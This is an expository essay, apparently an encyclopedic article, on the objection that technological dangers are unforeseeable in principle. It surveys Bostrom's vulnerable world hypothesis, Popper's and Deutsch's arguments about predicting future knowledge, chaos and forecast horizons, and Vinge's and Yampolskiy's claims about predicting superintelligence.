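# The "metaphysical blindness" objection: are technological dangers unforeseeable in principle?

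## What the objection says

The objection is to the unforeseeability claim, the view that humanity cannot foresee the dangers of technologies it has not yet invented. Some writers draw this conclusion because experts have often been badly wrong about future technology. The claim comes up mostly in debates about catastrophic risk, where people must decide how much to prepare for inventions that nobody has made and perhaps nobody has thought of. According to the objection, those who make the claim mistake a current shortcoming for a permanent one. People can miss a danger because they know too little, have no method for looking or never looked, and none of these reasons makes the danger impossible to foresee.

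The label "metaphysical blindness" for this supposed mistake has no established source. It sounds like the philosopher Günther Anders's phrase "apocalypse blindness", but that refers to a blindness with a specific cause. The Conversation's *Where have all the Luddites gone* recounts that he thought unquestioning faith in science and progress kept people from seeing the technological catastrophe around them. People can lose such a faith, so this blindness need not be permanent.

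### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible technology, idea or discovery. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white, and no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

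To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city, and he doubts that a ban on nuclear physics, or on glass, would have averted disaster.

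His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

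Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The urn fits the claim that technological dangers are unforeseeable, since someone drawing from an urn learns a ball's colour only by pulling it out. Bostrom recognises that this conflicts with his advice to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which makes little sense if every colour is "a complete surprise". He therefore suggests that the balls might have textures that correlate with their colours, or that strings might join some of them, so that pulling one drags others along. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković treats this change as a mild deviation from a picture of technology as essentially random. It seems to matter more than that, because if the balls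 have textures, someone can learn to predict colours from them, and the question becomes how much they can predict.

### Two kinds of limit

A limit on foresight is a limit in principle if no added knowledge, effort or computing power available before the event could remove it. For example, many household smoke detectors contain a speck of americium, a radioactive metal. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, no measurement could be used to predict which of its atoms will decay next.

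A practical limit comes from cost, method, attention or incentives, and it can shift when these change. Ćirković gives the example of his own car, which broke down one morning without warning. He could not tell which of its tens of thousands of parts had failed, but he could easily remedy this by asking a good mechanic, who would know roughly what the parts do and which tend to wear out.

Car failures are easier to predict than the dangers of a technology that does not yet exist, because mechanics can learn from the many cars that have already failed. Knowledge of a danger must also come before the technology does to count as foresight. That is why the definition of a limit in principle includes the words "before the event".

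### Four things to foresee

A person may foresee that a danger will come, what kind it will be, how it will cause harm, and on what date. People can be blind at one of these four levels of foresight and see well enough at another.

Nuclear weapons illustrate this. H. G. Wells wrote about nuclear warfare in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Ćirković says inspired Szilard. Wells foresaw the kind of danger nearly two decades before Szilard conceived of the chain reaction in 1933. Even then, Szilard understood the mechanism only in outline, and he did not know when a bomb would be built or have a good idea of how hard it would be to build.

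The scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, were in the opposite position. They knew when the explosion would come and what kind it would be, but they misunderstood its mechanism and so underestimated its size. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. According to Bostrom, they assumed that only lithium-6, one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6, the yield came to 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

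Bostrom's own paper works mostly at the level of kinds. He sorts possible black balls into four types:

- technologies that make mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups;
- technologies that give powerful actors, such as states, an incentive to cause it;
- technologies that tempt a great many people into slightly damaging acts that add up to devastation;
- technologies with a hidden risk, so that well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident.

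He illustrates these with altered histories and speculative cases, and he gives no dates. If a future catastrophe falls under one of his headings, somebody will have foreseen its kind. That may be a small achievement, since headings this wide exclude little, but it shows that the unforeseeability claim must specify the level of detail at which it applies. Hardly anyone would dispute that the dates of distant inventions are hard to predict. The claim that nobody can know even what sort of harm to look for is much bolder, and examples of missed dates do not support it.

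### The objection step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs like this:

1. The evidence for our ignorance of future dangers shows ignorance only relative to the knowledge that people have and the effort that they have made.
2. Knowledge and effort can change before a technology arrives.
3. A claim of permanent ignorance therefore needs a proof of its own, one that holds however much people come to know beforehand and however hard they look.
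4. Without such a proof, only present ignorance follows.

The usual evidence that technological dangers are unforeseeable is past surprises. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that when printing was new, nobody had a real idea of what it would lead to, and he thinks much the same of the early days of fossil fuels. Even if he is right, his examples show only what people foresaw with the knowledge they had and the effort they made. A determined attempt might have found much more. Ernest Rutherford's failure to foresee nuclear energy, for example, does not show that nobody could have foreseen it. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" in a speech, but Szilard had his idea on the same morning that he read a newspaper report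 of the speech.

Cowen also sets a high standard for foresight by asking how well people predicted the "final impacts" of the printing press and of fire, which amounts to asking whether they foresaw the whole later course of history. His own example of fire suggests that people can meet a lower standard. To mock excessive caution, he imagines an early objector who warns that everything will burn and that fire can kill people. Fire does burn things and kill people, so the objector correctly identifies the kind of danger while misjudging the balance of harm and benefit.

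At least one clear case also supports the premise that knowledge can improve in time. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated before the first test in 1945 that it would not. But the physicists already had a definite question to answer. Nobody can calculate the risk of a danger they haven't thought of, so the case supports the premise for dangers that somebody has already imagined and supports it less for the rest.

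*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast about artificial intelligence, calls it "a terrible error" to assume that no path exists because one cannot personally imagine one. It adds that experts may equally fail to imagine the ways in which progress could stall. Applied to predicting technological dangers, the warning counts against inferring a permanent limit from being stumped today, and equally against being sure that better methods will come along before the dangerous invention does.

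Serious defenders of a limit in principle on foresight have to give a separate proof of it, and some think they can. Karl Popper and David Deutsch, for example, argue that nobody can know today what people will discover only later. Such an argument does not rest on a list of surprises, so showing that past ignorance was curable would not refute it.

### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the objection is that anyone who says foresight is impossible has to prove it, and that the question stays open until they do. Ćirković argues this way in defending his proposal to map possible technologies in advance, writing that the burden of proving such a map impossible "sits upon the shoulders of the skeptic". He supports this by listing confident claims of impossibility that proved wrong. Auguste Comte held that nobody would ever determine the chemical composition of distant stars,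 Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computer technology had reached its limits.

Comte is the most useful example on the list because he made a claim about permanent ignorance, while Wright and von Neumann were talking about machines. Astronomers now read the composition of stars from their light. But a method for studying stars could arrive a century late and still refute Comte, whereas a method for spotting a dangerous technology has to arrive before the technology does. The list also leaves out impossibility claims that have held up, such as the one against perpetual motion machines. Ćirković himself concedes the main point, which is that the examples show where the burden of proof lies but not that the mapping problem is solvable.

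That burden is also lighter for anyone who makes a smaller claim. A person who says "we cannot foresee these dangers now, and we probably won't manage it in time" is asserting a practical limit, and needs evidence about how much effort and time foresight would take. The weak version is consistent with that claim.

The strong version holds that the dangers can be foreseen. Ćirković comes close to it when he writes that technology "must always be mappable", unlike highly abstract sciences or arts. His reason is that no branch of technology appears fully formed. Engineers develop, test and optimize it, and they can explain each step, usually in terms of existing or closely related technologies. If every invention depends on related ones in this way, a patient investigator could trace the connections from existing technologies to future ones.

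This argument has two gaps. First, engineers can explain each step once they have taken it, but it does not follow that anyone could have picked it out beforehand from the many that led nowhere. Second, mapping technologies does not by itself identify their dangers. Ćirković raises a version of this second problem through an imagined critic, who says that the worst threats may come through society and culture, for instance from advances in neurotechnology that bias public discourse worldwide, and that such scenarios may be too complex to model with the resources available for a long time. He answers with the failed impossibility claims, which support the weak version but have little bearing on the strong one.

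So a reader can accept the weak version and reject the strong one, which seems the safer position given these arguments. This position leaves open whether anyone will foresee the dangers.

### Opposite uses of the same claim

People who agree about almost nothing else argue from how hard the future is to predict. Bostrom stresses how little warning a black ball might give. A biology laboratory might publish a result, a blogger might work out how anybody could use it for mass destruction, and the time left to respond could be "as short as hours or days". He therefore argues that general safeguards, chiefly preventive policing and global governance, would have to be in place beforehand, though he leaves open whether they would be desirable all things considered.

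Cowen, writing about the risk that artificial intelligence destroys humanity, states the same ignorance more sweepingly, "No one can foresee those futures!", but draws the opposite conclusion, that "we should take the plunge". He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, and advises against answering the detailed arguments for such a risk on their own terms. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working future, so the longer people argue about the future, the gloomier they get. He does favour constructive work on making AI systems safe, and has funded some of it.

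Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers who spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the fact that its actions were unpredictable. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving extermination a one-in-a-hundred chance would not help either, because that probability depends on how finely one divides the list.

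Alexander objects to inferring safety from ignorance, so he can grant, for the sake of argument, however much ignorance Cowen claims. The objection to the unforeseeability claim concerns an earlier step, the inference from present ignorance to permanent ignorance. Neither Bostrom nor Cowen strictly needs that step, because a practical limit that lasts until the technology arrives would support both Bostrom's case for standing safeguards and Cowen's agnosticism about the decisions of 2023. The step matters most to someone deciding whether to fund research into future dangers. Such research might improve foresight if the limit is practical, but if the limit is one of principle, the money is better spent on something else, at least for whatever level of foresight the limit covers.

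## Whether future knowledge can be predicted

The best-known argument that foresight is limited in principle comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science. He set it out in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against historicism, his term for the view that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. He counted Marx among its chief defenders. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

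### Popper's argument

The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
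5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would outrun its resources and starve. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. New knowledge removed the danger in his case, but Popper's argument applies equally when new knowledge creates one.

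The argument depends on its second step, that future knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper thought this almost obvious, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest explains that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had one, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). Its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As a rough illustration, a machine might try to work out today which theorem it will prove tomorrow. If it correctly predicts both the theorem and the full proof, it has proved the theorem today. A faster machine might find the proof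 first, but then that machine has made the discovery, and nobody has predicted what it will find next. Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies of predictors, so adding more experts or computers does not help.

According to McDonough, Popper admitted that the proof was complicated and formal and that many people might doubt its significance. McDonough traces Popper's confidence in the second step to a more general belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. A clock is orderly, and someone can take a broken one apart to find the faulty piece, whereas clouds keep changing shape. But this belief supports a weaker conclusion than the proof does. McDonough says that an economist might predict the effects of a stimulus over the next few years with some confidence, but not over ten years and certainly not over fifty. If foresight fades gradually like that, it is not logically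 impossible, and how far ahead a danger lies matters a great deal.

### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a simpler version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). His example, summarised in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, is the wheel. Nobody could have predicted its invention, because anyone who described a wheel well enough to predict it would have invented it.

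MacIntyre calls the notion of predicting a radically new concept "conceptually incoherent". The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* sets this remark against some of Bill Gates's technology forecasts, but concedes that much of what Gates describes is not radical in MacIntyre's sense. This exception may cover many advances, since a cheaper battery or a faster chip needs a lot of work but perhaps no new concept. MacIntyre also allows for modest predictions, and thinks people need to be able to plan and predict in order to flourish.

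Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition if "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet. Once someone successfully predicts a piece of it, that piece no longer counts as future knowledge, so the definition doesn't show how much remains. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

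This seems logically correct, but most of Popper's conclusion still holds. The article also grants that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and that the same will probably be true of ours. The conclusion then depends partly on a conjecture from history rather than on logic alone, and it can't guarantee how much of the future is unpredictable.

### What the argument covers

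How much anyone can predict about an invention depends on how they describe it. Nobody could have described a wheel and axle in advance without inventing them. But someone who had watched people drag stones could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that an army with this invention could attack from further away. These predictions describe the invention's effects, not its design. A danger is also an effect, so people can often describe it without knowing the design.

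Popper's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that we can foresee how a danger will cause harm. If the harm depends on an undiscovered principle, nobody can fully explain in advance how it will come about.

The argument rules out foreseeing only the kinds of harm that nobody can describe without a new concept. In 1850 a novelist could have imagined a bomb that destroys a city, but not radiation sickness, because nobody yet had the idea of radioactivity. The argument doesn't rule out foreseeing a familiar harm, such as famine or epidemic disease, that has a new cause. Similarly, Mises Wire mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

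A forecaster can predict that some future invention will be dangerous without knowing what it will be. A general reason is enough, for example that inventions often give people more power and that people can use power to do harm. Popper's argument does not count against such predictions, although later knowledge may prevent the harm, as it did the harm Malthus predicted.

The logical argument doesn't rule out predicting the date of a discovery. A person can predict that somebody will prove a theorem by 2050 without discovering the proof. But such a date is hard to support with evidence, because people usually estimate dates by asking how much work remains, and they cannot list ideas that nobody has had.

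Popper accepted that some predictions about the future are possible. In the passage that Naimisha Forest quotes, he says that his argument is compatible with testing economic theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. It rules out predictions of history only so far as "the growth of our knowledge" may influence the outcome. Warnings about technology often have this conditional form. A biologist who says that a virus with a certain mutation would spread between people is predicting what would happen if the virus acquired the mutation and nobody contained it.

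An effective warning can also look like a failed prediction. McDonough remarks that Marx, by publishing his account of capitalism's internal flaws, gave capitalists a handbook for preventing the revolution he had predicted. This was bad for Marx's theory, but someone who warns of a dangerous technology hopes the warning will help people prevent the harm it predicts.

There is also usually a delay between a discovery and the technologies that use it. A blindness is a limit in principle only if it lasts until the dangerous technology arrives. Popper's argument no longer prevents anyone from working out the dangers once the discovery has been made. Szilard, for instance, thought of the chain reaction twelve years before the first bomb. The delay may be much shorter, and in Bostrom's imagined case of the blogger it lasts only hours or days. But its length depends on factors such as cost and engineering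 difficulty, so any blindness that remains after the discovery is a practical limit.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, draws a wider conclusion from Popper's argument. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told the podcaster Joe Walker that the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle because future knowledge will affect it, and nobody can predict future knowledge. A forecaster writing about energy in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy.

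Deutsch adds that a hint about future knowledge would not have been enough to predict its effects. Someone who had magically learned in 1900 that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that it would largely replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century, and that there would be no global warming. But nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would stigmatise nuclear energy. This argument goes further than Popper's second step, because the missing knowledge (or error, as Deutsch would have it) is political and moral as well as scientific. Deutsch even says that people cannot know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect, since even a prediction of the orbit of Mars holds only if nobody decides to move the planet.

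Deutsch still allows for prediction, which he distinguishes from prophecy, a claim about something that depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. A prediction follows from a good explanation, which for Deutsch is one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is meant to explain. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars because they have such an explanation of how planets move, and because nobody could interfere with the orbit without an extreme change in the human condition. Deutsch regards the prediction as a conjecture whose rivals have failed under criticism, and it may still turn out false.

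One of his favourite examples comes from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North, so there must be a southern continent. He was in effect predicting future knowledge, namely what explorers would find, and the prediction was coherent because the explanation was already available.

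Deutsch also told Walker that he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, an essay by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, for its explanatory arguments that the Soviet system could not last. Deutsch reckons that Amalrik was only five years out, though the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Amalrik was fairly close on the date, but he wrongly expected a war with China to cause the collapse.

The fate of a superpower surely depends on ideas that people have not had yet. If an explanation can still support a prediction about it, then Deutsch cannot be treating everything that new ideas might influence as a matter for prophecy. In practice he seems to ask how good the explanation is, which is a matter of degree. On that reading, his position leaves a good deal of room for foreseeing danger. For example, he thinks that people are doing too little to counteract artificially caused pandemics.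 Biologists already know how infections spread and that people can alter viruses, so people can foresee this danger from existing knowledge, without prophecy.

Deutsch is stricter about predicting that something will happen by a certain time. Walker asked him about a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that seems to promise immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had put it like that, it was a prophecy and he was wrong to write it. He said he could properly claim only that no known law of physics limits the human lifespan.

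### Whether such events have probabilities

Deutsch objects to estimates of catastrophic risk mainly because they use probabilities. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he contrasts the future of civilisation with Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in six chambers can calculate the chance of dying because they know all the possible outcomes and the process that selects one of them. Nobody knows this about civilisation, because the possible outcomes, the steps that lead to them and the options people will have along the way all depend on ideas that don't exist yet. Deutsch concludes that using probabilities here is a mistake, however cautiously someone chooses the numbers.

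In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, over the next hundred years. Walker raised this estimate with Deutsch, who rejects such figures unless they come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate how likely a body from the asteroid belt is to strike the Earth within a thousand years, but Deutsch thinks no one can estimate this for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant reservoir of comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy. He thinks that much of Ord's book consists of good arguments and proposals, and that the rest disappears in a "mist of prophecy".

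The comets' paths have nothing to do with human ideas, and better telescopes would presumably make an estimate possible. The limit in this case is practical, yet Deutsch still refuses to assign probabilities, so the unpredictability of knowledge can't be his only reason.

His other reason is his view that probability belongs to physical processes, such as the shuffling of a pack of cards, and that it is "a terrible mistake" to treat it as a feature of how people think about the pack. His critics, many of them Bayesians, say that probability describes reasoning from incomplete information. They can use the revolver as an example too. Once the cylinder has stopped, the bullet is in a definite place, and the player says "one in six" only because they don't know where. On this view, the forecaster of civilisation is reasoning in the same way as the player, but with much worse information.

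One critic tested the point with a bet on whether a commercially viable fusion plant would be running by 2030. A bet on either side would pay a hundred to one. Someone who had no idea should not care which side they took, yet most people would have a strong preference. A follower of Deutsch replied that he would pick a side, but that he could learn nothing about the state of the science from the feeling behind his choice. That reply is hard to defend if some people's feelings turn out to be right more often than others'.

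### Fermat's Last Theorem

The same follower argues that nobody can measure how far away a discovery is, and cites the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who had been obsessed with the problem for most of his life, was close to giving up. He took a final look at why his approach had failed and suddenly saw how to complete the proof.

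Nobody was better placed than Wiles to judge how much work remained, yet he seems to have misjudged it most badly when he was closest to finishing. The follower infers that the remaining gap had no measurable size. People can put bounds on an ordinary uncertainty, such as how often a pistol misfires, by testing pistols. But an insight is more like a change of perspective than a distance, and no fixed amount of work produces one.

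One reply is that Wiles was deciding whether to continue, not trying to state an accurate probability. Another is that somebody who sensibly calls many things unlikely should expect a few of them to happen, so a single surprise shows little. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem also lets us compare, at least roughly, how far mathematicians were from a proof at different times. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which gave mathematicians a definite route to a proof. They had better reason to expect one soon in 1990 than in 1890, even though they could not have said how much better.

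If such gaps had no measurable size, nobody could forecast research progress better than someone who gave every problem the same odds. Researchers can check this by scoring forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that mathematicians solve ten out of a hundred open problems within five years. A forecaster who gave each problem a 10 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A second forecaster gave 40 per cent to each of twenty problems, including eight of the ten that were solved, and 2.5 per cent to each of the rest, and scores 0.0675. If the second forecaster did this well over many lists of problems, they would evidently know something about future knowledge without having any of the proofs.

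The critics' evidence comes mainly from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some forecasters are consistently better than average at predicting geopolitical events, which depend on what people think and decide. Deutsch told Walker that he was not familiar with Tetlock's research. The critics also cite Dmitri Mendeleev, who used the periodic table to predict undiscovered elements.

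Deutsch's follower answers that the periodic pattern was the real discovery and that the new elements merely conformed to it. He also says that a forecast that computer chips will improve next year only refines existing knowledge. This looks like the fault that Mises Wire found in Popper, since anything that someone predicts stops counting as a discovery. His argument is stronger for ideas that nobody has conceived of. Forecasters can be scored only on questions that someone has thought to ask, and a good record over five years may not be much evidence of how well they can predict the next hundred.

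Some followers of Deutsch apply his argument to the risk from artificial intelligence. One of them criticises *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems overtake humans within a few years, for extrapolating the growth of knowledge from current trends. He believes that a truly general AI would require a new explanation of how people create knowledge, and that forecasters who admit uncertainty only about the timing are still making the same basic mistake. When another follower made a similar case, a critic replied that the same reasoning would rule out any judgement about nuclear war, since two nuclear powers have never fought a total war. Yet that follower had written two weeks earlier that the danger of nuclear war was greater than ever.

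### The charge of self-refutation

Deutsch also claims that prophecy is biased towards pessimism. Someone who imagines the future with today's knowledge can see today's problems, but not the solutions people have yet to create. His example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already found all of the more important fundamental laws, and that future discoveries would lie in "the sixth place of decimals". Relativity and quantum theory soon proved him wrong. Deutsch points out that Michelson would not have listed the expansion of the universe even among the unlikely discoveries, because he had not conceived of it.

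Michelson was too pessimistic about the prospects for physics, but the physics he failed to imagine led to nuclear weapons as well as the transistor. Anyone who believed him in 1894 would have worried too little about what physicists might find. Deutsch also told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and he attributed the later pessimism to a change in the intellectual climate. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that prophecy itself makes people pessimistic.

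His critics ask how he could know that forecasts are biased toward pessimism if the future is unknowable. The claim that forecasts are too gloomy is itself a forecast that things will go better than people expect. And a person who thinks their own estimates are too gloomy should make them more optimistic, for example by allowing some probability for a discovery that removes the problem, until they can no longer tell whether they are too gloomy or too hopeful.

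Deutsch's position isn't quite self-refuting, because people can know that a method errs in one direction without knowing the right answer. A census that misses everyone without an address gives too low a figure, even if nobody can say by how much. Similarly, a forecaster who relies on today's knowledge leaves out the solutions that nobody has thought of yet, but also the dangers. To say that forecasts are too pessimistic overall, Deutsch needs a reason to believe that the missing solutions outweigh the missing dangers.

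He offers one in his answer to Bostrom's urn. Every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones, he told Walker, because fundamental knowledge can protect people even from dangers they don't yet know about. He adds that past civilisations perished because they lacked a little more knowledge, for example about hygiene or irrigation, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed one. This is at least an explanation, as his own standard requires, but its conclusion is about the effects of knowledge that nobody has created yet. The civilisations he cites also did not know how to build anything like a nuclear weapon.

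## Other arguments for a limit in principle

Popper's argument applies only where the future depends on new knowledge. People also give other arguments for a limit in principle: small errors grow until they make a forecast useless, nobody can predict an agent more intelligent than they are, and nobody can allow for an outcome they have never thought of.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results, even though each result follows exactly from its starting point. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a number on a printout. The printout had rounded the computer's value of 0.506127 to 0.506. Lorenz expected nearly the same weather as before, but within a few simulated months the two runs no longer resembled each other.

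A forecaster who measures the starting point of such a system makes some initial error, δ. While the error is small it grows roughly exponentially, so after a time t it is δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of error growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecaster's horizon:

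T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement adds little time to the forecast horizon. Errors double every (ln 2)/λ. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds (ln 1,000)/λ to the horizon, or about ten doubling times, since 1,000 is close to 2¹⁰. If errors doubled every two days, the forecaster would gain about 20 days. Gaining another 20 would take measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

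The length of the horizon depends heavily on λ. Even the planets move chaotically, but errors in their calculated positions take several million years to double, so Deutsch can use the orbit of Mars as his example of something predictable.

The formula does not establish a limit in principle, because some finite accuracy would be enough to forecast to any date, however distant. There would be such a limit only if no instrument could reduce the initial error below some minimum. Quantum mechanics may set that minimum, because nobody can measure a particle's position and momentum exactly at the same time.

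Lorenz later raised the possibility that very small errors double faster than bigger ones, because small eddies in the atmosphere change faster than large storms. If each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only half as much as the one before, the gains might be four days, then two, then one, and the total would never exceed eight days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at around two weeks.

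A forecaster can still know something about events too far ahead to predict exactly. Consider a sequence that starts with a number between 0 and 1, and in which each number x is followed by 4x(1 − x). On average, errors double at each step. Someone who knows the first number to within a millionth can predict the sequence to within a tenth for only about 17 steps, and knowing it to within a billionth adds just ten more. But for almost every starting number, in the long run a third of the sequence falls below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. The forecaster therefore can't predict the thousandth number, but can say that it has a one in three chance of falling below 1/4.

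Weather and climate differ in the same way. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular July day thirty years from now, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it, because the Earth's tilt gives France more sunlight in July. Errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere grow until they are as large as the ordinary range of weather, but they don't change that range.

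Something similar happens with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Some behave so intricately that running them step by step seems to be the only way to find out what they will do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), quotes a finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that simpler automata can reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems, though not the small-scale details.

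It is hard to say how closely the history of technology resembles any of these systems. Nobody has equations for it or knows how fast errors in predicting it grow, so the formula can't be used to calculate a horizon. Parts of it do look sensitive to small causes. Szilard thought of the chain reaction after reading a newspaper report, which he might have missed. But after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, groups in Paris and New York found within months that it releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. If Szilard had never had his idea, somebody else would probably have had it soon after fission was discovered.

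A small accident could have changed the date of the first atomic bomb, and perhaps which war it was ready for. Chaos mainly makes it hard to foresee dates and exact sequences of events. It is much less of an obstacle to foreseeing the kind of danger or how it would cause harm, because these depend on physics, which such accidents don't change.

The comparison with climate is also imperfect, because climate forecasts rely on the same processes producing much the same range of weather, while an invention can change the range of possible outcomes. Statistics about wars before 1945, for example, came from a world without nuclear weapons. Insurers can predict next year's car accidents from last year's because driving changes slowly, but forecasters have much less evidence about what a new technology will do.

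### Minds greater than our own

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own, probably between 2005 and 2030. Progress would then become so fast that people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

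That is evidence about what novelists find hard, but identifying a danger takes much less detail than writing a novel. Vinge himself named several dangers that could follow the singularity, including human extinction and a world in which minds like ours survive only as parts of larger systems.

Five years later, in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He thought it most likely that superhuman intelligence would emerge very suddenly from a network of many small parts, and next most likely that it would never emerge, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Since he could rank these possibilities, he could evidently foresee something about this future.

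Yampolskiy offers a proof. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a more intelligent system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
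4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument applies only to someone who predicts every decision correctly. People might still predict most decisions, or at least those that the situation forces, as when a chess grandmaster has only one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

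The second step also assumes that the prediction comes in time. A person with a copy of the program and unlimited patience could in theory work through it by hand and learn what it will decide, despite being slower than the program. But such a forecast would usually come too late to warn of a danger.

If we count speed as part of intelligence, the argument comes close to establishing a limit in principle on predicting the exact behaviour of the first superintelligence. Before it exists, nobody can use an equally intelligent machine to help predict it. Later systems may be more predictable, since people could use earlier ones to study them. The limit also applies only to dangers from agents that make decisions, not to dangers such as toxic chemicals, which can surprise people without outwitting them.

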